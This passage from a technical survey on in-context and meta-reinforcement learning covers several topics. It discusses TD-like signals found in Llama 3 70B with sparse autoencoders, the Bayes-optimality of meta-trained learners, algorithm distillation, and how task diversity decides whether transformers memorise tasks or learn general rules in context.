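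| Xie and colleagues: weighted softmax TD | One repeated softmax layer, most weights fixed | Random, finite, with every state in the context | Values that TD would leave unchanged | The TD weights reach the lowest possible loss as context and then depth grow |
| Liang and Lai: SARSA, actor-critic | One linear layer | Random and sufficiently varied | Imitation of the algorithm's update | Training converges if it starts close enough |
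| Mo and colleagues: softened Q-learning | One softmax and one linear layer, most weights fixed | Random and sufficiently varied | Imitation of the algorithm's update | Training converges if it starts close enough |

The lowest-loss results extend an earlier result for linear attention in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They mean that no other weights of the permitted form do better in the limit. Other weights may do equally well, and gradient descent may never reach any of these optimal weights.

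The convergence results are stronger but apply to imitation, where people choose the inner algorithm and supply its output as the correct answer. This makes it less surprising that the algorithm appears in the network, as in algorithm distillation. None of the five papers proves that a network starting from random weights will learn a reinforcement learning algorithm when trained for accurate values or high reward. The evidence for that comes from experiments such as those on Boyan's chain, in which the expected pattern appeared in small networks whose designers already knew what to look for.

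### Error signals inside Llama

A large language model has no such blueprint. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) searched for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, a text-prediction model with 70 billion weights.

The first experiment used a simplified two-step task. The model chose left or right to enter one of two rooms, then chose again and received a reward that depended on both choices. Each of the 100 runs had 30 episodes, and actions in the first seven were random. The model did clearly better than chance and often found the best policy, but a version with 8 billion weights did not. A Q-learning model fitted to the large model's choices predicted them better (a score of 2,729, where lower is better) than one that used only immediate rewards (2,864).

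Llama represents each token as 8,192 numbers, which pass through 80 blocks of layers. A single number usually contributes to many concepts, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. Demircan and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder for each block, a small network that translates the 8,192 numbers into a set of features and then reconstructs the numbers from them. A penalty on activity keeps most features at zero at any moment, which makes each feature more likely to represent a single concept. The researchers could then compare each feature with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learning model.

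The best-matching feature, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error, so the two shared about a third of their variation. The feature jumped when the model met an unexpected reward or an unexpected room. Since the researchers picked it as the best of many features in 80 blocks, the correlation alone is weak evidence. They therefore set the feature to zero before each choice, and the model earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Zeroing the least correlated feature in the same block did not make the choices less like Q-learning. When the researchers forced the TD feature to a strongly negative value, later representations of both values and TD errors became less accurate.

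In a second experiment, Llama read the records of Q-learning agents moving through a five-by-five grid and predicted their next actions. It predicted the same actions better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it was not just continuing a familiar sequence. Several features correlated with the agents' TD errors at 0.75 or higher. Switching off four of them, each in a different block, made the predictions much worse, while switching off four control features had little effect.

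These interventions are good evidence that Llama uses a signal resembling a TD error, but they do not establish that it applies the TD update. Many learning methods need some measure of surprise, and Demircan and colleagues also found high correlations with the errors of a learner that ignores future rewards. Similar signals appeared in a third task, where the model read a random walk through a network of 15 nodes and there were no rewards, so the signal may belong to a more general way of predicting sequences. To identify the algorithm, researchers would also have to find where the model multiplies the error by a learning rate and adds the result to a stored value, a step they can locate in the small transformers.

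### How far this is from large agents

These constructions differ greatly from the agents that people train on reward at scale. The small networks receive ready-made features and estimate values with a linear formula, often from a few dozen transitions. ReLIC, a 2024 agent for embodied tasks, learns in context over 64,000 steps. Both ReLIC and DeepMind's Adaptive Agent must learn what to notice, what to remember and when to explore. Moeini and colleagues list the outer-loop algorithms that trained such agents, including a modified PPO for ReLIC and Muesli for the Adaptive Agent. For the inner loop, they hypothesise only that the network runs some "known or unknown" reinforcement learning algorithm, and they list the reasons for its wider generalisation among the field's open problems.

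Exploration is the largest missing piece. In the control experiments of 2026, people wrote the exploration rule, whereas RL² had to learn one. A large agent could also combine something like TD with shortcuts like those RL² learned on the reversed bandits. Its rewards would rise with experience whether or not it did this, so improvement in context cannot identify the inner algorithm. Interventions like those on Llama could narrow the possibilities, but researchers must guess which signal to look for, and a new algorithm produced by training might not use any signal they already know.

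## Does the choice of training tasks determine which learning rule emerges?

To identify the algorithm a network runs, researchers can work out what the best possible learner for its training tasks would do and check whether the network does the same. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) set out the theory for this in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, arguing that if an agent with memory fully optimizes its average score over a task distribution, it must act Bayes-optimally for that distribution.

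### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

The argument is simplest for prediction. Let each training task be a coin with its own probability θ of landing heads. The outer loop draws a coin from the task distribution P(θ) and flips it several times. Before each flip, the network receives the results of the earlier flips, but not θ, and outputs a probability of heads. Its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

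Now take all the training sequences that begin with the same history h, say heads, tails, heads. Suppose heads comes next in a fraction q of them. The network has received the same inputs in all these sequences, so it has to make the same prediction p in each. Its average loss on the next flip is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. The network therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only if its prediction after each history equals the fraction of times heads follows that history in training.

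The sequences that share a history come from many different coins. Bayes' rule gives the share that comes from coin θ:

P(θ | h) = P(h | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(h | θ′) P(θ′)

where the sum runs over all coins θ′. Each coin lands heads next with probability θ, so

q = Σ P(θ | h) θ

This is the standard Bayesian prediction, an average over all coins that gives more weight to those that make the history more likely. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule, because the training data already contain this weighting. Coins that often produce a history contribute more of the sequences that begin with it. The argument also applies to dice, words or any other observations.

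### Two learners from the same code

The Beta distributions are a convenient family of task distributions for coins. Beta(1,1) makes every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Beta(10,10) concentrates on nearly fair coins, with over 60% of them between 0.4 and 0.6. For coins drawn from Beta(a,b), the Bayesian prediction after s heads in n flips is

p = (a + s) / (a + b + n)

The estimate (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) in the earlier bandit example was the case a = b = 1.

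Suppose a designer trains two networks with identical code, one on coins from Beta(1,1) and the other on coins from Beta(10,10). If training succeeds completely, both start by predicting heads with probability 1/2. After 3 heads in 4 flips, the first predicts 4/6 and the second 13/24.

| Heads seen | Trained on Beta(1,1) | Trained on Beta(10,10) |
|---|---|---|
| none in 0 flips | 0.500 | 0.500 |
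| 1 in 1 | 0.667 | 0.524 |
| 3 in 4 | 0.667 | 0.542 |
| 6 in 8 | 0.700 | 0.571 |
| 60 in 80 | 0.744 | 0.700 |

With three heads in every four flips, the first network reaches a prediction of 0.7 after 8 flips and the second after 80. The difference becomes clearer when the prediction is written as an update:

p ← p + (x − p) / (a + b + n + 1)

Here x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and n counts the flips before this one. The rule has the same form as V ← V + α(r − V), with a learning rate that starts at 1/3 for the first network and 1/21 for the second. Neither number appears in the code. The lower rate suits nearly fair coins, because 3 heads in 4 flips of such a coin is mostly luck, and a network that reacted strongly to it would make worse predictions.

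As in the bandit tasks, the network has to keep counts. Here it must count heads and tails but doesn't need to store their order, so heads then tails can lead to the same memory state as tails then heads. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells on sequences of ten flips. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid much like the one the theory predicts, with one point for each pair of counts.

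### The same tasks with a different training signal

For agents that act, the best learning rule depends on the training objective as well as the tasks. Ortega and colleagues describe two ways of training an agent on the same tasks. If the agent is trained to maximize its total reward, as in RL², the optimum is the Bayes-optimal policy. If it is trained to predict the right action for each task, as in DPT, the optimum is Thompson sampling.

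In the earlier example, the left machine pays with probability 0.55 and the right one is untried. The Bayes-optimal choice depends on how many pulls remain, but the choice made by a network trained on expert labels does not. The network chooses the right machine 45% of the time because that machine is better with probability 0.45.

Designers can also change the learning rule by changing how often each task occurs. An average score doesn't reflect how much results vary, so the learner that maximizes it takes no special care to avoid rare disasters. Ortega and colleagues suggest adjusting each task's frequency according to how well the agent does on it, which can produce a more cautious learner.

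### Do trained networks match the theory?

The theory describes a perfectly trained network. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested it on networks trained in practice. They chose ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each lasting 20 steps, for which they could compute the Bayesian solution. The prediction tasks included predicting flips of coins whose biases were drawn from Beta(1,1), Beta(0.5,0.5) or Beta(1,5). They trained ten LSTM networks on each task.

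The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayesian agents. The ten networks trained on each task differed early in training, then approached the Bayesian solution along similar paths. In the examples shown, the match also held when an episode continued to 30 steps.

Two agents can behave alike but compute differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states. They gave a network and a Bayesian agent the same inputs, and trained a second, small network to translate the states of one into states of the other. One agent simulates the other if the other's states, translated into its own, follow the same course as its own states and lead to the right outputs. The Bayesian agents simulated the trained networks very well, but when the networks simulated the Bayesian agents, the outputs were sometimes wrong. Mikulik and colleagues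 suspect that the networks retain more information than they need. A Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads. A network may be in two different states, because the training objective doesn't reward it for discarding the order of the flips, and no translation can turn one state into two.

In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well into those of the Bayesian agent. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to reach a different state after every history, so its state implicitly records the whole history, including the counts. Being able to read the counts from a network's state is therefore little evidence that training put them there or that the network uses them. The network's outputs are better evidence, and so is the overall arrangement of its states, which in untrained networks did not resemble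 that of the Bayesian agents.

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) presents a way to examine a network's assumptions without looking inside it. The researchers trained a transformer on flips of coins whose probabilities of heads were drawn from Beta(1,1). They then had it generate a long series of flips from an empty context and recorded the share of heads. Over many repetitions, these shares were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, like the probabilities of the training coins. When the transformer started with 5 heads in 32 flips, the shares closely followed the exact Bayesian answer, Beta(6,28). A single prediction is a weaker test because networks trained on Beta(1,1) and Beta(10,10) both give 1/2 for the first flip, even though the series they generate would look very different.

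Agreement is harder to achieve when an agent has to seek information. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the simulation test on six classes of tasks. One was a harder version of Wang and colleagues' eleven-machine bandit, in which one machine's payoff reveals which of the others pays 5. Ordinary RL² networks struggled on tasks that required actively seeking information and did not reach the best policy, but a modified design learned it from the same tasks. One part of that design learned only to predict the next observations and rewards, and a second part learned from reward how to act on the first part's summary of the past.

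### What the best imitator does

Algorithm distillation also trains a network with log loss, so the argument about coins applies to it with the source algorithm's next action in place of the next flip. Ma and colleagues derive the result. If task M occurs with frequency ρ(M), and P(x | M) is the probability that the source algorithm produces the context x in that task, the best imitator chooses action a with probability

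π(a | x) = Σ P(M | x) P(a | x, M)

where P(M | x) is proportional to ρ(M) P(x | M) and the sum runs over all tasks. Ma and colleagues read this as a network that first infers the task and then acts as the source algorithm would in that task.

Ma and colleagues define the source algorithm as a rule that chooses its actions from the context alone. Under that definition, the training tasks shape an imitator less strongly than they shape a predictor of coins, contrary to what this reading suggests. P(a | x, M) is the same for every task, and the weights P(M | x) add up to 1, so the average is the source algorithm's own choice. With a complete history, the best imitator of UCB is therefore UCB, whatever the task distribution, at least for histories that can occur in training. This agrees with the reversed bandit, where the distilled transformer kept working after the task frequencies changed.

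The average over tasks matters when the source algorithm's choices depend on information missing from the context. This happens when the context drops old episodes, or when the source agent's weights also reflect the experience of parallel copies, as in A3C. The imitator must then infer the missing information, and what it infers depends on the training tasks.

Such guessing can go badly wrong. In the example of two machines that pay with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4, this happens if the left machine is better in half the training tasks, the source algorithm has already settled on the better machine, and the context holds only the latest pull. In these records, a pull on the left always means that the left machine is better, even if the pull paid nothing, so the best imitator repeats whatever pull is in its context. On a new task with an empty context, it picks a machine at random. That pull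 then enters the context, and the imitator repeats it forever.

Ortega and colleagues' method for Thompson sampling avoids this problem. During training, the network chooses the actions and the expert supplies only the labels. Because the network's pull carries no hidden information about the task, only the payoff counts as evidence. If the left machine pays nothing, the probability that it is the better one falls from 1/2 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6) = 1/3, so the network chooses it one time in three.

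### Where the guarantee ends

The theory assumes that the outer loop finds the best possible network, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. The outer loop can fall short of this, as it did when RL² did worse than the Gittins index on long bandit problems. Hoppmann and Scholz add that recurrent agents are very sensitive to their starting weights, to the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm and to how much history their hidden state captures.

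A network can also lack the memory that the best rule requires. Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM with networks that saw only a window of recent steps. Short windows hurt performance badly. On some tasks, a window as long as the whole episode restored almost all of the lost performance, while on others performance stopped improving before the window reached that length.

Even an optimal learner is limited by the tasks it was trained on. Suppose every training coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.6. After 100 heads in a row, the Bayes-optimal probability of heads on the next flip is about 0.6. A coin that always lands heads would explain the data far better, but it had zero probability in training, so its probability stays at zero however many heads the learner sees.

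The theory does not cover histories that never occur in training. If every training coin has two heads or two tails, heads are never followed by tails, so the network's prediction after that history has no effect on its training loss. Many rules then share the lowest loss, and the architecture, the starting weights and the details of training determine which one the network follows. Ortega and colleagues note that runs with different starting weights can also produce different memory states, and that a network's behaviour on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well it generalizes.

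Aswadi and colleagues encountered this problem in linear regression. They trained a transformer on only eight regression tasks and then gave it examples from a new one. The beliefs they recovered from the transformer matched neither the Bayesian answer for the eight training tasks nor the answer for the broad family from which they had drawn those tasks. They could not tell whether the transformer followed some third rule or their method had failed. The example shows that knowing the training task distribution is not always enough to predict a network's behaviour outside it.

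Designers usually face the reverse problem of finding tasks that produce an ability they want. In 2019, Ortega and colleagues knew of no formal language that could describe the structure of tasks well enough to let designers solve this problem.

### Learners that nobody set out to train

Researchers designed the task distributions in all these experiments, but GPT-3 learned from ordinary text. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that documents can serve as tasks. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is processing. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property the concept.

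A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" is not a normal biography. But its examples share a concept, and the same inference can find it:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt)

Each further example multiplies the odds in favour of the right concept, so if each one triples the odds against a rival, four examples multiply them by 81. The jumps between examples reduce this gain, because biographies rarely go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model's answers become as accurate as possible with enough examples, if each example carries more information about the concept than the jumps take away. The proof assumes that the model fits its training text perfectly, that the concept occurs in that text, and that hidden Markov models generate the text. In a hidden Markov model,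 each word depends on a hidden state, and the states follow one another with fixed probabilities.

They then trained small models on artificial text built from five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs both learned in context, and did better with more and longer examples. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept or had random transitions. It also failed on prompts from concepts absent from training, as the coin example would suggest. Language models can do more than this, since the ones Gao and Gao studied could use invented labels. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some new concepts by recombining parts of familiar ones.

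The experiments also show how little the training loss reveals about learning in context. These are the results for a vocabulary of 50 words and prompts with 64 examples:

| Model | Loss on new text | Accuracy in context |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text but much better at using the examples. Prompts are rare in the training distribution, so models can respond to them very differently with almost no effect on loss.

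Researchers dispute whether large language models are Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner's current prediction equals the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by the probability it assigns to each outcome. This is called the martingale property. After 3 heads in 4 flips, the learner trained on Beta(1,1) predicts heads with probability 2/3. Its next prediction will be 5/7 after heads and 4/7 after tails, and the weighted average, ⅔ × 5/7 + ⅓ × 4/7, is again 2/3. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate this property on data whose order carries no information, where it should hold. Bayesian inference may still be a useful approximation of their behaviour, but this evidence counts against an exact match.

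Ortega and colleagues argue that meta-learning can arise even from a single stream of data that isn't divided into documents or tasks. For example, a network with a small memory might predict one shop's daily sales while training continually adjusts its weights. Because the memory has a limited number of states, at least one must recur repeatedly over a long enough time. If the stream is cut each time that state recurs, every segment begins with the network's memory in the same state, but the shop may be in a different situation, perhaps before a holiday or during a price war. Each segment is then effectively a new task drawn from a distribution, and the network's loss falls if it learns to infer the shop's situation quickly.

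The designers of such a system may think they are training a predictor for one shop and may never have chosen a task distribution. Ortega and colleagues warn that people cannot easily control what a system learns to learn this way, and that the system could acquire undesirable properties. Their argument shows that the conditions for meta-learning can arise without anyone planning them. Whether a fast learner then emerges depends on how much it would reduce the loss and whether the network has enough memory and training to become one.

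## When does training produce a general learner instead of memorised tasks?

Training usually draws on a finite set of tasks, and a network can do well on them in two ways. It can store the tasks in its weights and use the context only to identify the current one, or it can learn each task from the context. Both strategies lower the training loss, but only the second helps with tasks outside the set.

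Suppose that the training set contains only two regression tasks, y = 2x and y = −x, and that the answers include noise of variance σ² = 0.25. A network that has stored both slopes can weight them by how well each one fits the examples:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ(y − wᵢx)² / 2σ²)

A network that has stored neither can use ridge regression, which for a single slope is ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

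| Examples in the context | True slope | Estimate from stored slopes | Estimate from ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5) | 2 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| (1, 1), (2, 2) | 1 | 2.00 | 0.95 |
| (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) | 1 | 2.00 | 0.99 |

The first row shows a training task with one noisy answer, and the stored slopes allow the network to ignore the noise. The other rows show a new task, where the stored slopes give the wrong answer no matter how many examples the context contains, while ridge regression gets closer to the right answer with each example.

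*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls these strategies the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor. Both are Bayesian, but they have different priors. The memorising predictor's prior covers only the tasks in the training set, while the generalising predictor's prior covers the wider family from which the designers drew those tasks. No strategy has a lower training loss than the memorising predictor, so it is surprising that networks ever learn the generalising one.

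### Bursty data and rare classes

The first clues came from asking why GPT-3 learned in context even though nobody had arranged its training text into tasks. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) suspected that the statistics of language were responsible. Words are bursty, meaning that a surname, for example, may be absent from thousands of pages and then occur ten times on one. A few words are also very common, while most are rare.

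Chan and colleagues built these properties into an image-labelling problem using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A transformer received eight drawings with their labels and had to label a ninth. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could solve the whole problem by memorising labels. In bursty sequences, the ninth drawing's character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead copy the label from there.

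Two tests distinguished in-context learning from reliance on the weights. In one, the context contained two characters absent from training, randomly labelled 0 and 1, so only in-context learning could achieve more than 50% accuracy. In the other, the context did not contain the character the network had to classify, so the network had to rely on its weights.

Raising the share of bursty sequences or the number of characters improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. With the bursty share fixed at 90%, in-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and flipping the drawings. In-context learning also improved when the drawings of each character varied more. This surprised Chan and colleagues because variation makes the problem harder, but the variation evidently hampered memorising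 more than comparing.

In most of these experiments, a network learned either to memorise labels or to learn new ones in context, at the expense of the other ability. Large language models have both, and Chan and colleagues reproduced this by making some characters much more common than others. They made the frequency of the x-th most common character proportional to 1/x^α. With α = 1 and 12,800 characters, the most common one accounts for about a tenth of all draws. At this α, the network memorised the labels of the common characters and still learned new labels in context. With equal frequencies it learned only in context, and with a much steeper skew it lost that ability. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this formula with α close to 1, although Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may differ in other training set-ups.

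The architecture mattered as well as the data. Recurrent networks with as many weights as the transformer never did better than chance on the in-context test, even after a broad search over training settings. This failure is specific to the set-up, since LSTMs outperformed transformers on Xie and colleagues' artificial text. The findings about data have held up better. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) still treats rare tokens, burstiness and variation within classes as the conditions that favour in-context learning, which otherwise appears much later in training or not at all.

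### A threshold in the number of tasks

Linear regression allows a sharper test because researchers can calculate each predictor's exact output. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew M lists of eight hidden weights from a normal distribution and trained a transformer only on problems that used those lists. Each problem had new inputs and noise, and the context held up to 16 examples.

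With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor, performing excellently on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. With 32,768 training tasks, it did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, including tasks halfway between two training tasks, where the memorising predictor still failed.

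Training used 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 per task when there were 32,768 tasks, which may have been too few for the network to memorise each task. To check, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences while keeping the tasks the same. The extra training moved the network away from ridge regression when there were between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, and closer to it when there were 32,768 or more. They place the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, where the direction changes.

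Raventós and colleagues also replaced each stored task in the memorising predictor with a small cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new problems. At moderate numbers of tasks, the transformer still did better than this predictor, so it was not using a blurred memory of its training tasks.

Beyond the threshold, the network is no longer Bayes-optimal for its training set. Its training loss is higher than the memorising predictor's, and this shortfall allows it to solve new tasks. A designer who predicted its behaviour from the best rule for the 32,768 training tasks would therefore be wrong. The correct prediction comes from the best rule for the normal distribution those tasks were drawn from, even though the network was trained on only a finite sample of it.

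The threshold also depends on the network and the problem. It roughly doubled each time the number of hidden weights doubled, from 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 weights to 2¹⁶ with 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible weights grows much faster, rising exponentially. For a smaller transformer, the threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

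### Learning rules that transfer to other datasets

New regression problems still belong to the same family as the old ones. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, wanted a learned rule that would work on entirely different data, as gradient descent does. They generated training tasks from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied the pixels of every image by the same random matrix and shuffled the ten labels. A transformer went through a sequence of these images, predicting each label from the labelled images before it.

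The transformer's behaviour went through three phases as the number of training tasks increased. With few tasks, it labelled images from the training tasks correctly from the start and did not improve during a sequence. With more tasks, it improved as it saw examples, but only on training tasks, so it was using the examples to recognise which training task it was doing. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it also improved on new scramblings of the digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Rising accuracy during a sequence is the usual sign of in-context learning, but the second phase shows that it can occur in a network that cannot learn a new task.

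These are accuracies in percent on the hundredth image, after 99 examples. MAML and the three in-context methods below it trained only on tasks made from MNIST. Guessing would give about 10%.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 70.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 14.8 | 10.2 |
| MAML | 53.7 | 48.4 | 36.3 | 17.4 | 11.3 |
| LSTM | 25.4 | 28.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
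| Transformer | 73.7 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 19.4 | 14.6 |
| VSML | 79.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 24.1 | 17.5 |

The transformer learned faster than gradient descent on all five datasets. VSML, an earlier system in which many parts of the network share the same weights, did slightly better, but its designers had built in structure that favours general learning. Every method scored low on the two datasets of colour photographs. When Kirsch and colleagues first passed the images through a network trained on ordinary photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45%, and the learned rule still worked on the other datasets.

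The LSTM's poor results led Kirsch and colleagues to compare architectures with different amounts of memory, meaning how many numbers can carry information from one example to the next. Accuracy depended much more on memory than on the number of weights. An LSTM layer with 1,000 units has four million weights in its recurrent connections alone, but only 2,000 numbers to store what it has learned about the current task. A transformer stores new keys and values for every example, so its memory grows with the context.

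More tasks also made training harder, lengthening the plateau before the loss fell. The loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then suddenly dropped, so stopping at 30,000 would have suggested that the network could not learn to learn. Larger batches shortened the plateau, and it disappeared when Kirsch and colleagues used the same order of labels in part of every batch. The network first memorised this easy part and then learned the general solution.

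### Learning that fades

Chan and colleagues had noticed that some of their networks lost part of their in-context learning ability as training continued. Some sequences in those runs were not bursty, so the context did not always contain the answer and memorising had an obvious advantage. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) removed that advantage by making every sequence bursty. They also trained for up to 50 million steps, compared with 500,000 in the earlier experiments. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling.

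Deeper networks also lost in-context learning. Using more characters or more drawings per character raised the peak, but more characters slowed the decline, while more drawings per character made it steeper. A skew with α = 1 delayed both the rise and the fall, and with α = 2 in-context learning never appeared. Singh and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they replaced the drawings with token representations from the LLaMA language models.

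The most effective remedy was a penalty on large weights. At a suitable strength, it stopped the decline for as long as the experiments lasted, but it left the network with little or no in-weights learning. Only stopping training at the right time preserved both abilities. Developers can't find that time from the training loss, so they have to test in-context learning separately during training.

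Singh and colleagues did not experiment on large language models. They suggested that the many rare words in text may have delayed the decline in those models, and warned that the practice of training small models for longer and longer could eventually expose it.

### Explanations in terms of competing strategies

It remained unclear why in-context learning appears if memorising eventually gives a lower loss, and why it fades if copying from the context already gives the right answer.

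On the second question, Singh and colleagues proposed that copying is never quite exact. Softmax attention always gives some weight to examples that do not match, so a label stored in the weights can yield a slightly more confident answer. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reported evidence consistent with this. When the context contained the exact drawing the network had to label, in-weights learning lost its long-run advantage and in-context learning persisted. "Coopetition" refers to the finding that the two strategies both help and compete with each other during training.

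Wurgaft and colleagues offer an answer to both questions by modelling a network's behaviour as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising predictors. In this model, each predictor's weight depends on how well it explains the training data and how complex it is to implement. The generalising predictor is simpler because it does not require a list of tasks, so it dominates early in training. The memorising predictor has lower loss, and this advantage accumulates with training until it outweighs the extra complexity.

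In a simplified version of the argument, if memorising lowers the loss by 0.001 per sequence and adds a complexity penalty of 1,000 in the same units, it becomes worthwhile after a million sequences. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the list to be memorised and so roughly doubles the penalty. If it also halves the reduction in loss, because the training tasks now leave smaller gaps between them, memorising becomes worthwhile only after four million sequences. This agrees with Wurgaft and colleagues' finding that the time until a network switches to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks.

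Their formula, with three fitted constants, almost perfectly predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training on three kinds of problem, including linear regression and a version of the coin-flipping task with more than two outcomes. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) gives a similar account and supports it by estimating the complexity of the trained networks. Neither result explains how gradient descent strikes this balance.

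Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, looked for that process inside a small transformer. They conclude that the outcome depends on which of two parts of the network develops first. More tasks slow down the part that memorises, and past a certain number of tasks the part that learns from the context develops first. The threshold in this model depends on the relative speed of the two parts, whereas a common alternative view is that networks generalise when they run out of room to memorise. The theory also explains why, near the threshold, some training runs end in memorising and others in general learning. Designers working there therefore cannot tell from their settings which kind of system they will get.

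Whether in-context learning always fades given enough time is partly a question about infinitely long training, which researchers can answer only by extrapolation. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports experiments in which each task was a random rule for generating sequences. The time until the network memorised its K tasks grew roughly as

1 / (7,000 − K)²

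so going from 3,500 tasks to 5,250 would make it four times as long, and with 7,000 or more the network would never memorise them. A separate extrapolation, based on the share of tasks that networks had memorised by the end of training, put the limit at about 5,000. Raventós and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained their smaller transformer for four times as long. Below the threshold it came close to ridge regression and then moved away, and above the threshold it kept getting closer.

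*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows the same split in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. The loss on new tasks rises during training when there are 10 training tasks, but falls steadily when there are 100. The thresholds in these studies range from fewer than 100 tasks to more than 16,000, so a designer cannot use them to predict how many tasks a new system will need.

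### Recognition or learning in trained agents

Agents that learn by trial and error also need varied training tasks, as Laskin and colleagues found with Key-to-Door. Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) showed in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* that designers can reduce this need by building part of the learned rule by hand. They gave a distilled transformer a fixed attention pattern that finds earlier points in the context where the same short sequence of events occurred. In Key-to-Door with 100 training goals, ordinary algorithm distillation levelled off at a poor score, while the modified network came close to the best possible score. They calculated that the modified network needed 27 times less data than the original method. But in Dark Room, neither version could generalise from only 10 goals.

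Zisman and colleagues also cite fading as a reason such agents are hard to train. Their runs lasted only 10,000 steps and measured how sensitive the networks were to training settings, so they did not test whether agents lose in-context learning as Singh and colleagues' networks did.

Agents such as RL² may have adapted by using their history to find the most similar training tasks and then acting as if they were in one of them. Moeini and colleagues report this hypothesis as an explanation for the agents' narrow success. It is also consistent with RL²'s failure on the reversed bandit.

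Success on new tasks of the same kind can't rule out that a network has memorised its training tasks. RL² trained its network on bandits whose payoffs could take any value between 0 and 1. After enough training bandits, every new one closely resembles one of them, so a network that treated it as that one would play almost as well as a network that learned the new payoffs from scratch. Experiments on prediction suggest better tests. Raventós and colleagues tested their network on tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks, and Kirsch and colleagues tested theirs on a different dataset from the one used in training.

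Some later agents have passed tests of the second kind. Moeini and colleagues describe a 2023 agent by Louis Kirsch and colleagues that trained on tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and could then balance a pole on a moving cart. The robot and the cart have different bodies and controls, so the agent probably didn't succeed by matching the new task to a similar one from training. As with the scrambled digits, Kirsch and colleagues had randomly mixed the agent's observations and actions during training.

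When Moeini and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, progress on other benchmarks was much more limited. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, several agents could handle new positions of a familiar object. On the version with many kinds of manipulation, Moeini and colleagues report a result for the 45 kinds used in training, but not for the five held back for testing. In Procgen, a collection of 16 simple video games, agents struggled to learn games they had not been trained on unless they received expert demonstrations.

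### The Adaptive Agent and randomly generated worlds

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which Jakob Bauer and colleagues presented in 2023, is the best-known attempt to get general learning from scale and variety. It trained by reinforcement learning on tasks from XLand 2.0, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds with different layouts, goals and rules. The agent used a transformer as its memory. Moeini and colleagues report that it generalised better with larger models, longer training and more varied experience.

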